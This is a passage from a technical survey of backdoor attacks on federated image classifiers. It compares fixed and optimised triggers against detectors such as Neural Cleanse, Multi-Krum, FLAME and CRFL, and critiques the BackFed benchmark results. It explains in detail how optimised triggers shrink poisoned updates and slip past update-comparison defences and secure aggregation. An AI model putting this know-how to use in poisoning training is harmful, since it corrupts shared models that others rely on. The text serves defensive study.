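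| Finished model | The server and everyone who receives the model | A small patch that sends every picture to one class | A shortcut that a search for small patches may miss |
| Inputs at use | Whoever runs the model | A repeated, often visible mark | A fainter mark, or a different one on each picture |

### Training inputs

In federated learning, images stamped with a trigger and given false labels stay on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker gains little by disguising them. Clean labels and invisible poisoning would still help someone who tampers with an honest hospital's records without controlling its computers, because the hospital could inspect its own data.

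The server also loses statistical information by not seeing the training data. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) rank detectors by the information they receive in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. A defender who has the training data can do at least as well as one who has only the trained model, because they could train the model themselves and apply the same test.

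The main theorem assumes a defender who knows far more than a server does. The defender has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, but doesn't know the attacker's method. The data contain a backdoor with probability one half. If the number of possible examples is unlimited, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some backdoor for which it is wrong half the time, no better than guessing. If the number is finite, reliable detection requires a training set that grows with it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. No real dataset comes close to the size required.

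The theorem rules out a detector that works against every backdoor. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors aimed at particular attacks can still work, so how fixed and optimised triggers compare depends on the details of each test.

### Client updates

The case for optimised triggers is clearest in the updates. When a model trains on a picture, let $p$ be the vector of probabilities it gives to the classes, and let $e$ have a 1 for the class on the label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is then

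$$p-e$$

Suppose a client puts a white square on a picture of a cat and labels it "bird". The model hasn't been trained on the square, so it assigns 0.99 to "cat" and 0.01 to "bird". The gradient with respect to the two class scores is (0.99, −0.99), which has a length of 1.40. With an optimised trigger, the model might already assign 0.40 to "cat" and 0.60 to "bird". The gradient at the first training step would then be (0.40, −0.40), with a length of 0.57, about 60% smaller.

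The same vector, $p-e$, is a factor in the gradient of every weight. The last layer's gradient is $(p-e)\,\phi^{\top}$, and its length is the length of $p-e$ times the length of the feature vector $\phi$. If the two triggers give feature vectors of similar length, the first change to the last layer also shrinks by about 60%.

The optimised trigger's gradient is still conspicuous near the end of training. A clean image of a cat that the model classifies correctly with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient of length 0.014. The optimised trigger's gradient is about forty times as long, and the white square's is about a hundred times as long.

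The formula also predicts the direction of the change. Training moves the last layer's weights along $\phi$, so a trigger that produces the features of real birds gives an update like that of an honest client with many pictures of birds. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) attacks federations whose clients each adapt the shared model to their own data. It optimises the trigger to produce such an update by bringing the backdoor task's gradient and loss closer to those of the main task.

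Not every optimised trigger should have this advantage. EDBA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, searches for a trigger without considering the target class. Suppose its trigger makes the model mistake the cat for a truck, with probabilities of 0.1 for "cat", 0.1 for "bird" and 0.8 for "truck". If the client labels the picture "bird", the gradient has a length of 1.21, not much less than with the white square.

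A trigger can also leave the features too close to those of the original picture, which should make the update larger. Qiao and colleagues nevertheless list such closeness among the aims of FTA. Suppose the client changes only the last layer and needs to raise the bird-minus-cat score by 5 for the triggered cat without changing the clean cat's score. The increase must then come from the difference between the two feature vectors, so the length of the weight change must be at least 5 divided by the distance between them. If that distance is 5, a change of length 1 may be enough, but if it is 0.5, the length must be at least 10. To keep the update small, the trigger should move the features far from the cat's and towards the birds'.

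Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, prove a related bound. Suppose that a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ to each of $n$ inputs would make the model give the attacker's answer. Then there is a change to the weights of one layer that produces the same answers without altering the inputs, and its size is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$, the smallest singular value of the layer's outputs, is small when those outputs are nearly redundant. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $n=100$ and $\rho=2$, the bound is 0.5. A trigger that halves the remaining distance to the target class halves the bound. Lyu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they analysed CerP. However, the proof requires a layer with at least as many outputs as there are clean and backdoored examples together. It also shows only that a small weight change exists, and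 a client's ordinary training may settle on a larger one.

In the extreme case of this argument, the trigger needs no training. If the model already gives triggered cat pictures a probability of 0.99 for "bird", the attacker can send an honest update, and no inspection of updates will find anything wrong. But such a trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, not a backdoor. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, this was the case for about half the pictures. When the trigger does need training, the size of the update also depends on how many training steps the client takes, how many of its pictures carry the trigger and whether it scales the result.

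Small updates can still point in an unusual direction. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) presents AlignIns, a defence that checks each update's overall direction and compares the signs of its largest entries with those of the majority. On CIFAR-10, AlignIns reduced F3BA's success rate from about 94% to between 2% and 5%, whether the data was split evenly or unevenly across clients. This shows that optimising a trigger doesn't guarantee a normal-looking update. However, the result is a weak test of the argument above because F3BA's trigger search also ignores the target class.

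### Features

Images with a fixed trigger pattern tend to form their own cluster in feature space. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the model responding too strongly to the trigger and learning a shortcut that bypasses its ordinary features. An optimised trigger should weaken both tendencies because it already produces some of the features the model associates with the target class.

A one-dimensional example shows how much overlap matters. Suppose a defender scores each picture by how unlike the target class its features are, and flags every score above 3. If scores for genuine members follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), the defender flags 0.13% of them. The defender catches 99.9% of pictures with a fixed pattern if their scores follow N(6, 1), but only 0.6% of pictures with an optimised trigger if their scores follow N(0.5, 1).

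In a batch of 9,900 clean and 100 triggered pictures, the defender would flag about 13 clean pictures in either case. With the fixed pattern, nearly all 100 triggered pictures would join them, and with the optimised one probably one or none. A lower threshold would help little, since catching half of the optimised triggers means flagging 31% of the clean pictures as well. According to a lemma that Pichler and colleagues use, the best possible test of a single picture, when clean and triggered ones are equally likely, has an error rate of

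$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The error rate is 0.13% for the fixed pattern and 40% for the optimised one.

A group of triggered pictures is easier to detect than a single one. The average score of 100 optimised pictures would be about 0.5, five times its standard error of 0.1. But the defender would have to know which pictures to average.

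The usual trigger loss does not guarantee a mean as low as 0.5, because it keeps falling as the target score rises, even after a triggered cat has moved past the real birds. This may have happened with A3FL. SPA matches the features directly, and Tan and Shokri trained the model against a discriminator. Both methods target the overlap between triggered cats and real birds.

A more basic difficulty is that the server has no triggered pictures to score, so it has to use substitutes. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences that do this. MASA makes each client's model unlearn the main task on a set of clean pictures and flags models whose loss rises unusually fast. It relies on the weights behind a backdoor being mostly inactive on clean pictures. MARS calculates a "backdoor energy" for each neuron and compares the highest values across clients.

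If a backdoor reuses the features of real birds, clean pictures of birds will activate many of the same weights, so MASA's assumption should become less reliable. Spreading a backdoor over more neurons should likewise lower the peaks that MARS detects. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on both defences but left testing the attacks to later work.

### The finished model

Once training is over, a defender can search the model for a trigger without having seen one. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced this method, known as trigger inversion. For each class $y$, the defender looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $q$ that turn clean pictures into that class:

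$$\min_{m,\,q}\;\sum_x \ell\big(f_w((1-m)\odot x+m\odot q),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at every position in the picture, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The first term favors triggers that work, and the second penalizes the sum of the mask's values. During the search, the defender adjusts $\lambda$ so that the trigger works on more than 99% of clean pictures. If the model has a backdoor, the target class should need a much smaller mask than the other classes.

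To decide what counts as much smaller, the defender finds the median mask size and the median distance of the masks from it, then multiplies that distance by 1.4826. A class's anomaly index is its mask's distance from the median size divided by this product. The defender flags small masks with an index above 2. If the median size is 61 and the median distance is 5.5, a mask of size 16 has an index of 5.5 and a mask of size 51 has an index of 1.2.

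The method favours small patches because their penalty is lower. A solid 4 × 4 square has a penalty of 16. A faint trigger that changes every pixel of a 32 × 32 picture by 0.05 needs a mask value of at least 0.05 at all 1,024 positions, so its penalty is at least 51, even though people would notice the square sooner.

In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean models had one below 2. Testing clean models is rare. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all defence studies test only backdoored ones and so report no false-alarm rate. The method wrongly flagged 23 healthy classes in one backdoored face-recognition model and one healthy class in another. Larger triggers were harder to find. On traffic signs, the method could not detect white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes,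 it still found triggers covering 39% of the picture, because healthy classes there needed larger masks.

However, a trigger that an attacker computes from the model can still be detected. Two of the six models had triggers designed to excite particular neurons. In both, the search found a smaller trigger in a different place, with masks of 311 and 574 instead of the attacker's 3,481 and 3,598, and flagged the target class. A defender can detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger if training has also created a smaller shortcut to the same class.

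The comparison between classes can also fail because models have universal adversarial perturbations even without a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that inversion therefore sometimes finds a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. If many unpoisoned classes have small perturbations, a small mask for the target class is less unusual. The paper also notes that a trigger made to look like a natural reflection can have a large L1 norm while barely changing how the picture looks. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), where the backdoor activates only when parts of the trigger occur together, the search returned masks covering most of the picture for every class, and the ranking failed. That test took place outside federated learning.

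IBA and FTA compute a new perturbation for each image. Trigger inversion searches for one mask and one pattern that work on all images, so it can succeed only if the model also responds to a common trigger.

*Attack of the Tails* proves that checking whether a network agrees with a correct labelling rule on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in all cases. The paper also shows how to hide a backdoor from searches that follow gradients. For example, a unit could stay switched off unless the average of 3,072 pixel values exceeded 0.6. If each value is random and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of the unit switching on is below 10⁻²⁶, and while it is off it provides no gradient for the search to follow.

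This second result protects optimised triggers less than it protects rare inputs, because an attacker who finds a trigger by following the model's gradients has shown that a gradient search can reach it. A defender with clean pictures could run much the same search, but limit the largest pixel change instead of penalising the mask. The defender would still have to tell a planted weakness from the ones that honest training leaves behind.

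### Inputs at use

Only the person or device running the model is certain to receive triggered pictures. Invisibility can help a federated attacker here, because a white square in the same corner of many pictures would be easy to notice, while a faint or changing pattern would not. A person who saw both the picture and the answer would still notice that the model had called a cat a bird.

A program can check the features instead. *Neural Cleanse* finds the neurons that respond to the trigger it has recovered, then filters out pictures that activate them strongly. In the six backdoored models, the 1% of neurons most relevant to the backdoor responded at least three times as strongly to triggered pictures as to clean ones. Of the neurons most important to either the recovered trigger or the original, between 58% and 89% were shared by both in the four models with a white square, but only 10%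 and 12% in the two models whose triggers targeted particular neurons. A filter built from the recovered trigger could therefore miss the attacker's own, and *Neural Cleanse* reports that triggers targeting particular neurons were more resistant to filtering.

The one-dimensional calculation applies directly here because the triggered picture is among those inspected. In a federation of phones, however, each phone would have to run the check itself or send its owner's pictures elsewhere, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

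### Uneven data and secure aggregation

Honest updates vary more when data are uneven across clients. Suppose a server scores updates the way the defender above scored pictures, and the scores of malicious updates from a fixed pattern follow N(6, 1). If uneven data double the standard deviation of honest scores from 1 to 2, the server must raise its threshold from 3 to 6 to keep the same false-alarm rate. It then catches half of those malicious updates instead of 99.9%. Fixed patterns also become harder to catch, so the optimised trigger loses part of its relative advantage.

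A server with a strict threshold excludes honest clients with unusual data. In *Attack of the Tails*, the attacker trained on pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labeled "truck", while ten honest clients had correctly labeled pictures of the same planes. Krum never chose an update from any of the ten. In another test, Krum rejected an honest client with 588 extra pictures of planes from WOW, another airline, and the shared model then classified such planes poorly.

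Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. In a simple version with two clients, they agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message looks random to the server, but the number cancels in the sum. Because the server cannot see individual updates, it cannot run Krum, AlignIns, MASA or any other test that compares clients.

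The sum also hides a malicious update among honest variation. If nine honest scores follow N(0, 1) and one score from a fixed-pattern trigger follows N(6, 1), their total has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3.16. With the threshold at three standard deviations, the server would detect the fixed pattern in 13.5% of such rounds and an optimised trigger at N(0.5, 1) in 0.2%. Even these rates assume that the server knows how honest totals are distributed. Under secure aggregation, a fixed pattern therefore already goes undetected in most rounds, and optimising the trigger to disguise the update gains the attacker little.

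The server can still add noise to the combined model or search the finished model for triggers. Clients can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the length, or norm, of their updates is within a set limit without revealing the updates. Fenaux and colleagues therefore recommend norm limits for secure aggregation. An optimised trigger that needs less training should fit within such a limit more easily than a fixed one.

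### Large and small deviations

*Hammer and Anvil* organises these defences around one quantity, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$d=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}]-\mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}]\,\big\|_2$$

Defences that reject outliers or limit each client's influence work best when $d$ is large. Fenaux and colleagues call these defences the anvil and argue that each one stops backdoors with $d$ above some value $d_1$. Their hammer is a removal step, in which the server trains the combined model further on a small set of clean data. This should erase weakly planted backdoors, those with $d$ below some value $d_2$, but removing stronger ones would reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker facing both defences can succeed only when $d$ is between $d_2$ and $d_1$. They conjecture that a well-chosen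 pair of defences can close this gap.

The tests used CIFAR-10, 20 clients and an attacker who knew the defence and every honest update. One malicious client was enough to beat Krum, norm clipping or the removal step alone, and four could beat the most resistant single defence. Adding the removal step to three of the outlier defences kept the attack success rate between 14% and 36%, even with eight malicious clients. With uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), the range was 13% to 38%. The three combined defences had clean accuracies of 75% to 80%, compared with about 85% for the undefended model.

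All three combinations require the server to examine individual updates. When Fenaux and colleagues combined removal with norm clipping, which can work under secure aggregation, four malicious clients achieved a 68% success rate.

An optimised trigger should reduce $d$ and so help the attacker get past the anvil. On this account it should also make the backdoor easier for the hammer to remove, leaving the attacker no better off, but this assumes that a small deviation means a weak backdoor. A small update can have a high success rate if the trigger gets most of its effect from features the model already has. Further training on clean data moves the model towards one trained only on clean data, and DOPA's trigger worked on about half the images even on such a model. For a trigger like this, there may be no value of $d$ below which removal succeeds.

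The experiments don't settle this. The adaptive attacker optimised its updates, and the earlier attacks that Fenaux and colleagues also tested (BadNets, DBA, Neurotoxin and model replacement) don't optimise their triggers.

### A certificate and the size of a trigger

Most defences offer only test results, but *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee. After each round, the server clips the shared model's weights to a maximum length and adds random noise. To classify a picture, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and takes a majority vote. The result comes with a certified radius. If the attacker's changes to the training examples had an L2 norm below that radius, the vote is the same as it would have been without those changes, apart from a small chance of estimation error.

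Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. The radius is

$$\mathrm{RAD}=\frac{\sigma}{L\,A}\sqrt{\frac{-\log\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}{2\,C}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level in the attack round, and $L$ limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient. $A$ grows with the number of attackers, the share of their data they poison and the factor by which they scale their updates. $C$ is a product of factors below 1, one for each later round, so honest training after the attack increases the radius. If a lone attacker doubles its scaling factor, $A$ doubles and the radius halves.

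The radius depends on the total change, regardless of how visible it is. IBA's final limit of 0.05 on each of 3,072 values allows an L2 norm of up to 2.8. A 5 × 5 square that changes 75 values by 0.5 has a norm of 4.3. The faint trigger's norm is only about a third smaller, though most people would notice only the square. The experiments in *CRFL* used a trigger with a norm of 0.1. Spread evenly over an MNIST digit, that would change each pixel by less than one level out of 255. FTA's limit of 2 is 20 times as large.

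More noise increases the radius but lowers accuracy. Fang and Chen found that noise strong enough for the radius to cover F3BA's trigger stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports higher radius values for its own method than for CRFL. Some of the CRFL values are negative, which is impossible for a distance, so it is unclear how to compare them with the size of a trigger.

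The proof also makes assumptions that exclude many of the newer attacks. It requires a convex loss, and Xie, Chen and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and so no learned features to align. Their attackers all train in the ordinary way on altered examples in the same round, then scale their updates. SPA replaces the ordinary loss during the attack, so the proof doesn't cover it. The $L$ they derive for logistic regression accounts for changed pixels but not changed labels, although their attackers changed both.

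Even a valid certificate guarantees only that the vote agrees with a model trained on clean data. If a trigger already causes that model to misclassify an input, the vote can match its output and still give the attacker's answer.

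## Simulated federations: designers' results and an independent benchmark

In theory, an optimised trigger lets a malicious client send a smaller, more ordinary-looking update. To test whether such updates get past a server's defence, researchers simulate a federation and measure how many malicious updates the server rejects and how often the trigger works on the shared model. The BackFed benchmark measured both and found that they often did not match, although people tend to treat the trigger's success rate as a proxy for the rejection rate.

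### How six detectors pick out suspects

Multi-Krum extends Krum, which keeps a single update. If the server receives $n$ updates and expects at most $m$ malicious ones, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours, then averages the updates with the lowest scores. Suppose five updates lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the server expects one attacker. Each score then uses two neighbours, and the scores are 5, 2, 2, 5 and 61, so the server drops the update at 8. If an honest client with unusual data sent that update and the attacker sent the one at 3, the attacker's update stays in the average.

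FLAME and DeepSight both use HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated points. FLAME applies it directly to the clients' weights, discards updates outside the main group, then clips the rest and adds noise. DeepSight first examines each update for signs of what the client trained on. This step relies on the assumption that a backdoored client's data are less varied than an honest client's.

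RFLBAT projects the updates into a low-dimensional space and looks for outliers. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from past rounds and flags clients whose updates don't match the prediction.

In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains the shared model before each round on an extra task made of pictures unlike the clients' data, such as random noise, then checks how each returned model performs on that task. Planting a backdoor also trains the model to respond to unusual inputs, so it should affect the extra task in a way that honest training does not.

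If optimisation makes malicious updates more similar to benign ones, Multi-Krum, FLAME and RFLBAT should catch fewer of them, since all three compare updates with one another. BackdoorIndicator should do worse only if the trigger's features overlap with those of a real class.

### What the attacks' designers reported

In the oldest of these results, from 2023, *A3FL* reports near-total success under norm clipping with one malicious client. Norm clipping shortens long updates but rejects none, so the result shows that the attack can work through short updates, not that a detector would miss them. The paper tests about a dozen defences, including rules such as Krum and the median that discard unusual updates or values. It notes that these rules often lower the shared model's accuracy because they also discard what honest clients have learned.

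Nguyen and colleagues likewise report that IBA gets past existing defences, but factors unrelated to its trigger help the attack. During training, the malicious client repeatedly moves its weights back inside a ball around the shared model it received, which limits the length of its update. They designed this step to defeat defences based on norms and distances, so IBA's success against such defences isn't evidence about optimised triggers in particular. They also assume that the attacker fully understands the server and its defences. For Tiny ImageNet they used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, which leaves most clients with very few classes. Honest updates then differ greatly, so malicious ones are hard to detect as outliers.

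The tests of SPA show the clearest contrast between trigger types. Zhu and colleagues used one malicious client, which the server selected about ten times. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Fixed trigger | A3FL | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.03% | 98.86% | 99.91% |
| DeepSight | 65.41% | 96.73% | 99.88% |
| FoolsGold | 61.49% | 98.86% | 99.14% |
| RFLBAT | 83.41% | 98.59% | 99.29% |
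| BackdoorIndicator | 3.51% | 53.90% | 98.31% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.40% | 96.03% | 99.96% |
| FLAME | 0.26% | 98.60% | 99.92% |

Multi-Krum and FLAME stopped the fixed trigger almost completely and had hardly any effect on the other two attacks. Fixed triggers also failed when the attacker disguised the update. PGD keeps its weights near the shared model, as IBA does, but its success rate was 0.71% under Multi-Krum and 0.20% under FLAME. Neurotoxin and Chameleon, which try to make a backdoor last longer, stayed below 0.4% under both defences. Optimising the trigger therefore seems to help an attack get past these defences in a way that constraining the update does not.

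The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, except under BackdoorIndicator. On traffic signs, A3FL succeeded less often than the fixed trigger under that defence (77.2% against 86.2%).

None of these figures shows how many updates the server rejected. Zhu and colleagues report only clean accuracy and attack success, and they call an attack stealthy and persistent if both stay high during training. SPA's 99.96% under Multi-Krum could mean that the server accepted its updates, or that the server rejected them all and the trigger worked anyway.

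That second possibility is plausible for SPA, whose trigger search looks for a weakness the shared model already has, which Zhu and colleagues call a "natural backdoor". The blended triggers they illustrate have a strength of 0.33. If a third of each pixel's value comes from the trigger, a pixel can change by up to 84 brightness levels out of 255, compared with the 8 or 16 usually allowed in the experiments on pooled data. A change that large might fool many unpoisoned models.

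Another of their experiments is open to the same two readings. Three independent attackers, each with its own target class, used A3FL in one federation. Without a defence, all three succeeded on at least 90% of pictures. With a detector in place, their success rates were:

| Defence | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 99.8% | 35.4% | 99.3% |
| FLAME | 99.5% | 39.3% | 99.4% |
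| BackdoorIndicator | 100.0% | 11.5% | 99.5% |

Zhu and colleagues suppose that such gaps arise because at least one of several A3FL backdoors is detectable. But three very different detectors all stopped the same attacker. The detectors may have rejected updates from all three attackers, and two triggers may have worked anyway while the third failed because its target class was harder to reach without poisoning. SPA's second attacker did much better than A3FL's, with 85.8% under Multi-Krum and over 99% under the other two detectors, while its first and third attackers did slightly worse than A3FL's. Counting the rejected updates would show which explanation is right.

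### BackFed and its audit of the code

Dao and colleagues built BackFed in 2025 to run 14 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of 100 clients were malicious and the server drew 10 clients at random in each round. A Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 made the clients' data moderately uneven. The malicious clients had different datasets, and each put the trigger on 20 of the 64 pictures in every training batch.

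The model first trained for 2,000 rounds without attackers and reached 74.0% accuracy. It then trained for 300 more rounds with the defence on, to adjust to the new rule before the attack began. The attack lasted 300 rounds, and the success rates below are averages over the last 30. The server had no clean data of its own.

The benchmark is independent of the teams behind A3FL and SPA but not of the team behind IBA, because three of the benchmark's four designers also worked on IBA. It did not include SPA, so it provides no independent evidence about attacks that align features directly.

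Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's published code let the pixel values of triggered pictures range from −2 to 2, although they say the normalised inputs must lie between 0 and 1. On a scale of 0 to 1, a trigger could then be twice as bright as white, which is impossible in a real picture. Correcting the limits made the attack significantly weaker, though they don't say by how much. Whether the original limits were wrong depends on how the code normalises its inputs. Many programs subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which gives CIFAR-10 pictures a range of roughly −2 to 2, and the original limits would be reasonable on that scale.

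Dao and colleagues also found that most attacks add the trigger after the program has transformed the picture, whereas a real attacker can change only the picture itself. The code for 3DFed, an attack built to evade several defences, miscalculated a distance used by DeepSight, which badly weakened that detector. Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train and test the backdoor. The abstract of a newer version of the paper, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, repeats the general finding that bugs in several official programs inflated the reported results and that several popular methods do less well under standard conditions. The figures here are from the first version.

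Zhu and colleagues' A3FL results may include the same fault, because they followed the original implementations of the attacks they tested. Under Multi-Krum, A3FL succeeded on 96.0% of images in their test and 60.5% in BackFed, even though BackFed had ten times as many malicious clients and three times as many attack rounds. The correction could account for much of that difference, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

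Even with the correction, A3FL usually beat the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10. With plain averaging, A3FL's success rate was 96.9% and the fixed pattern's was 58.2%. With norm clipping, the rates were 90.0% and 48.9%, and Krum reduced them to 31.9% and 5.1%. IBA reached 100% under all three.

A3FL's advantage disappeared on FEMNIST, where the clients are 3,550 writers and the server drew 30 per round. With plain averaging, A3FL succeeded on 60.1% of the handwritten characters and the fixed pattern on 65.2%. Dao and colleagues suggest that small greyscale images give an optimiser too few options for finding a good trigger. That may be true of a 4 × 4 patch, but IBA, which changes the whole image, still succeeded 97.6% of the time.

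They conclude that no aggregation rule reliably stops optimised triggers, with Robust LR a partial exception. On FEMNIST, Robust LR cut A3FL's success rate to 0.2%, but a model trained under it from the start reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging. Krum offered a better trade-off there, cutting A3FL's success rate to 3.4% with 68.2% accuracy, but IBA still succeeded every time.

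Fixed triggers can also be effective when the server has no defence. In BackFed's text experiments, malicious clients trained a next-word model to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious" and scaled up their updates. The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and continued to do so for the 200 rounds tested after the attack ended.

### What the detectors caught

BackFed's most useful table, which covers only CIFAR-10, shows how often each detector identified the malicious updates. Each cell lists recall on the left and the attack success rate on the right.

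| Detector | Fixed pattern | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 12.2% | 84.5% / 60.5% | 81.8% / 100% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% / 39.0% | 36.3% / 93.8% | 35.2% / 100% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% / 51.9% | 20.0% / 93.5% | 20.0% / 100% |
| FLAME | 11.5% / 84.2% | 10.3% / 99.6% | 11.1% / 100% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 96.9% | 1.2% / 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% / 81.6% | 93.5% / 17.2% | 99.3% / 100% |

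The table doesn't support Dao and colleagues' claim that A3FL and IBA defeat all these detectors and reduce precision and recall to near-random or ineffective levels. Four of the six detectors caught almost exactly the same share of malicious updates whichever trigger the attacker used. DeepSight's recall fell, but from only 10.4%, and BackdoorIndicator's rose. The claim that success rates returned to between 60% and 100% is also wrong in one case, because A3FL reached only 17.2% under BackdoorIndicator.

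They may have judged detection by the attack success rate, which is much higher for the optimised triggers in almost every row. With Multi-Krum, however, the server caught IBA's updates nearly as often as the fixed pattern's. Ten malicious clients in 100 would send about 300 updates over the attack, so Multi-Krum missed about 51 with the fixed pattern, 47 with A3FL and 55 with IBA. Although these counts are similar, the attack success rates were 12.2%, 60.5% and 100%, respectively.

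In BackFed, Multi-Krum received the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know, and rejected exactly that many. Its precision therefore always equals its recall, and it rejected no honest updates in rounds without attackers. Its recall of over 80% shows that poisoned updates usually stood out from honest ones under these conditions, even when the trigger was optimised. A server that had to guess the number of malicious updates would either miss more of them or reject more honest clients.

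Precision better shows how the other detectors behaved. BackFed measured it only in rounds with a malicious client. Rounds averaged one malicious client overall, but about a third had none, so the measured rounds averaged about 1.5. Flagging updates at random in those rounds would give a precision of about 15%.

BackdoorIndicator's precision was between 10.7% and 13.7% with recall near 100%, which means it flagged almost every update. In a separate test with no malicious clients, it flagged 99.1% of updates. Its higher recall for A3FL and IBA therefore isn't evidence that it recognises optimised triggers. It did worse than chance against the fixed pattern, so malicious updates made up a larger share of the few it let through than of the round as a whole. This may be why the fixed pattern succeeded more often with this detector (81.6%) than without a defence (58.2%).

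FLDetector had 20.0% recall and 40.0% precision against every attack in the table, including two others with different triggers. The identical figures suggest that something unrelated to the poison determined which clients it flagged. On FEMNIST its precision was about 10.5%, close to the 10% that random flagging would give when a tenth of the clients are malicious.

The results on FEMNIST were quite different for IBA:

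| Detector | Recall, fixed pattern | Recall, A3FL | Recall, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 93.7% | 93.7% | 31.4% |
| FLAME | 69.4% | 63.0% | 1.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 42.7% | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 26.3% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| RFLBAT | 23.5% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| FLDetector | 21.4% | 21.3% | 21.1% |

FLAME, Multi-Krum and RFLBAT, the three detectors that compare updates directly, caught almost none of IBA's malicious updates. The theory predicts this if the trigger generator had already moved the triggered characters most of the way to the target class, so that the model needed little further training. IBA's projection step probably isn't the cause, because BackFed treats IBA as data poisoning and describes only its trigger generator. Against A3FL, recall fell much less, and DeepSight's recall didn't fall at all.

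Optimisation can therefore make updates much harder to detect, depending on the attack and the dataset. BackFed used the same attacks on CIFAR-10 and found little change in the performance of detectors that compare updates directly. FEMNIST differs from CIFAR-10 in its images, its network, how the data are divided and how many clients take part in a round. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

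### Why FLAME stopped a fixed pattern in one test and not in another

With the FLAME defense in place, the fixed trigger succeeded on 0.26% of CIFAR-10 images in the SPA experiments and on 84.2% in BackFed. Both used ResNet-18 and 100 clients, with ten per round, but their setups differed in many other ways.

| Condition | Zhu and colleagues | Dao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
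| Attack | 100 rounds | 300 rounds |
| Malicious updates, on average | About 10 | About 300 |
| Dirichlet parameter | 1 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned pictures in each batch | Not stated | 20 of 64 |
| Clean accuracy | About 92% | About 74% |
| ASR without a defence | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| ASR with FLAME | 0.26% | 84.2% |

The number of attackers affects how the updates cluster. With one malicious client, each round has at most one poisoned update, which FLAME can leave outside the main group. With ten, about a quarter of rounds have two or more, and similar poisoned updates can then form part of a denser group and look less isolated. More attackers also give FLAME more chances to make a mistake. If it had missed 88.5% of the poisoned updates in the SPA test, as it did in BackFed, about nine of the ten would have reached the shared model. The backdoor would then probably have worked much more than 0.26%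 of the time, so FLAME must have detected poisoned updates far more reliably in the SPA test.

More uneven data make honest updates more varied, so malicious ones are harder to detect. BackFed's figures fit this explanation well. A recall of 11.5% and a precision of 4.1% imply that FLAME rejected about four of the ten updates in each round that had an attacker. Rejecting four at random would have given a recall of about 40%. FLAME was therefore rejecting honest clients at a higher rate than malicious ones, and each rejection gave the remaining malicious updates more weight in the average.

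This could explain why the fixed pattern did better with FLAME than without any defence, but the server's learning rate may also have contributed. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for every defence that uses one, and they found that a low rate slows both the attack and the recovery from it. If plain averaging used this rate and FLAME did not, part of the difference in success rates would come from the learning rate.

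A client that puts triggers on more of its pictures usually sends an update that is easier to recognise, and Dao and colleagues attribute the weakness of the median and similar rules to a low poisoning rate. Zhu's team doesn't state its poisoning rate, so it is unclear which test's rate made FLAME's task easier.

The number of attackers cannot be the whole explanation either, because FLAME caught 69.4% of the fixed pattern's updates on FEMNIST, where 10% of clients were also malicious. FLAME may need more than ten updates in a round to find a reliable main group, or the settings that suited FEMNIST may not have suited CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to the minimum cluster size and that poor tuning can make it misclassify honest updates as malicious.

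The size of the gap between fixed and optimised triggers therefore depends heavily on the simulation. In the SPA experiments, only optimised triggers appear to evade the FLAME detector, but in BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests FLAME evidently failed against both.

### Triggers that work before any poisoning

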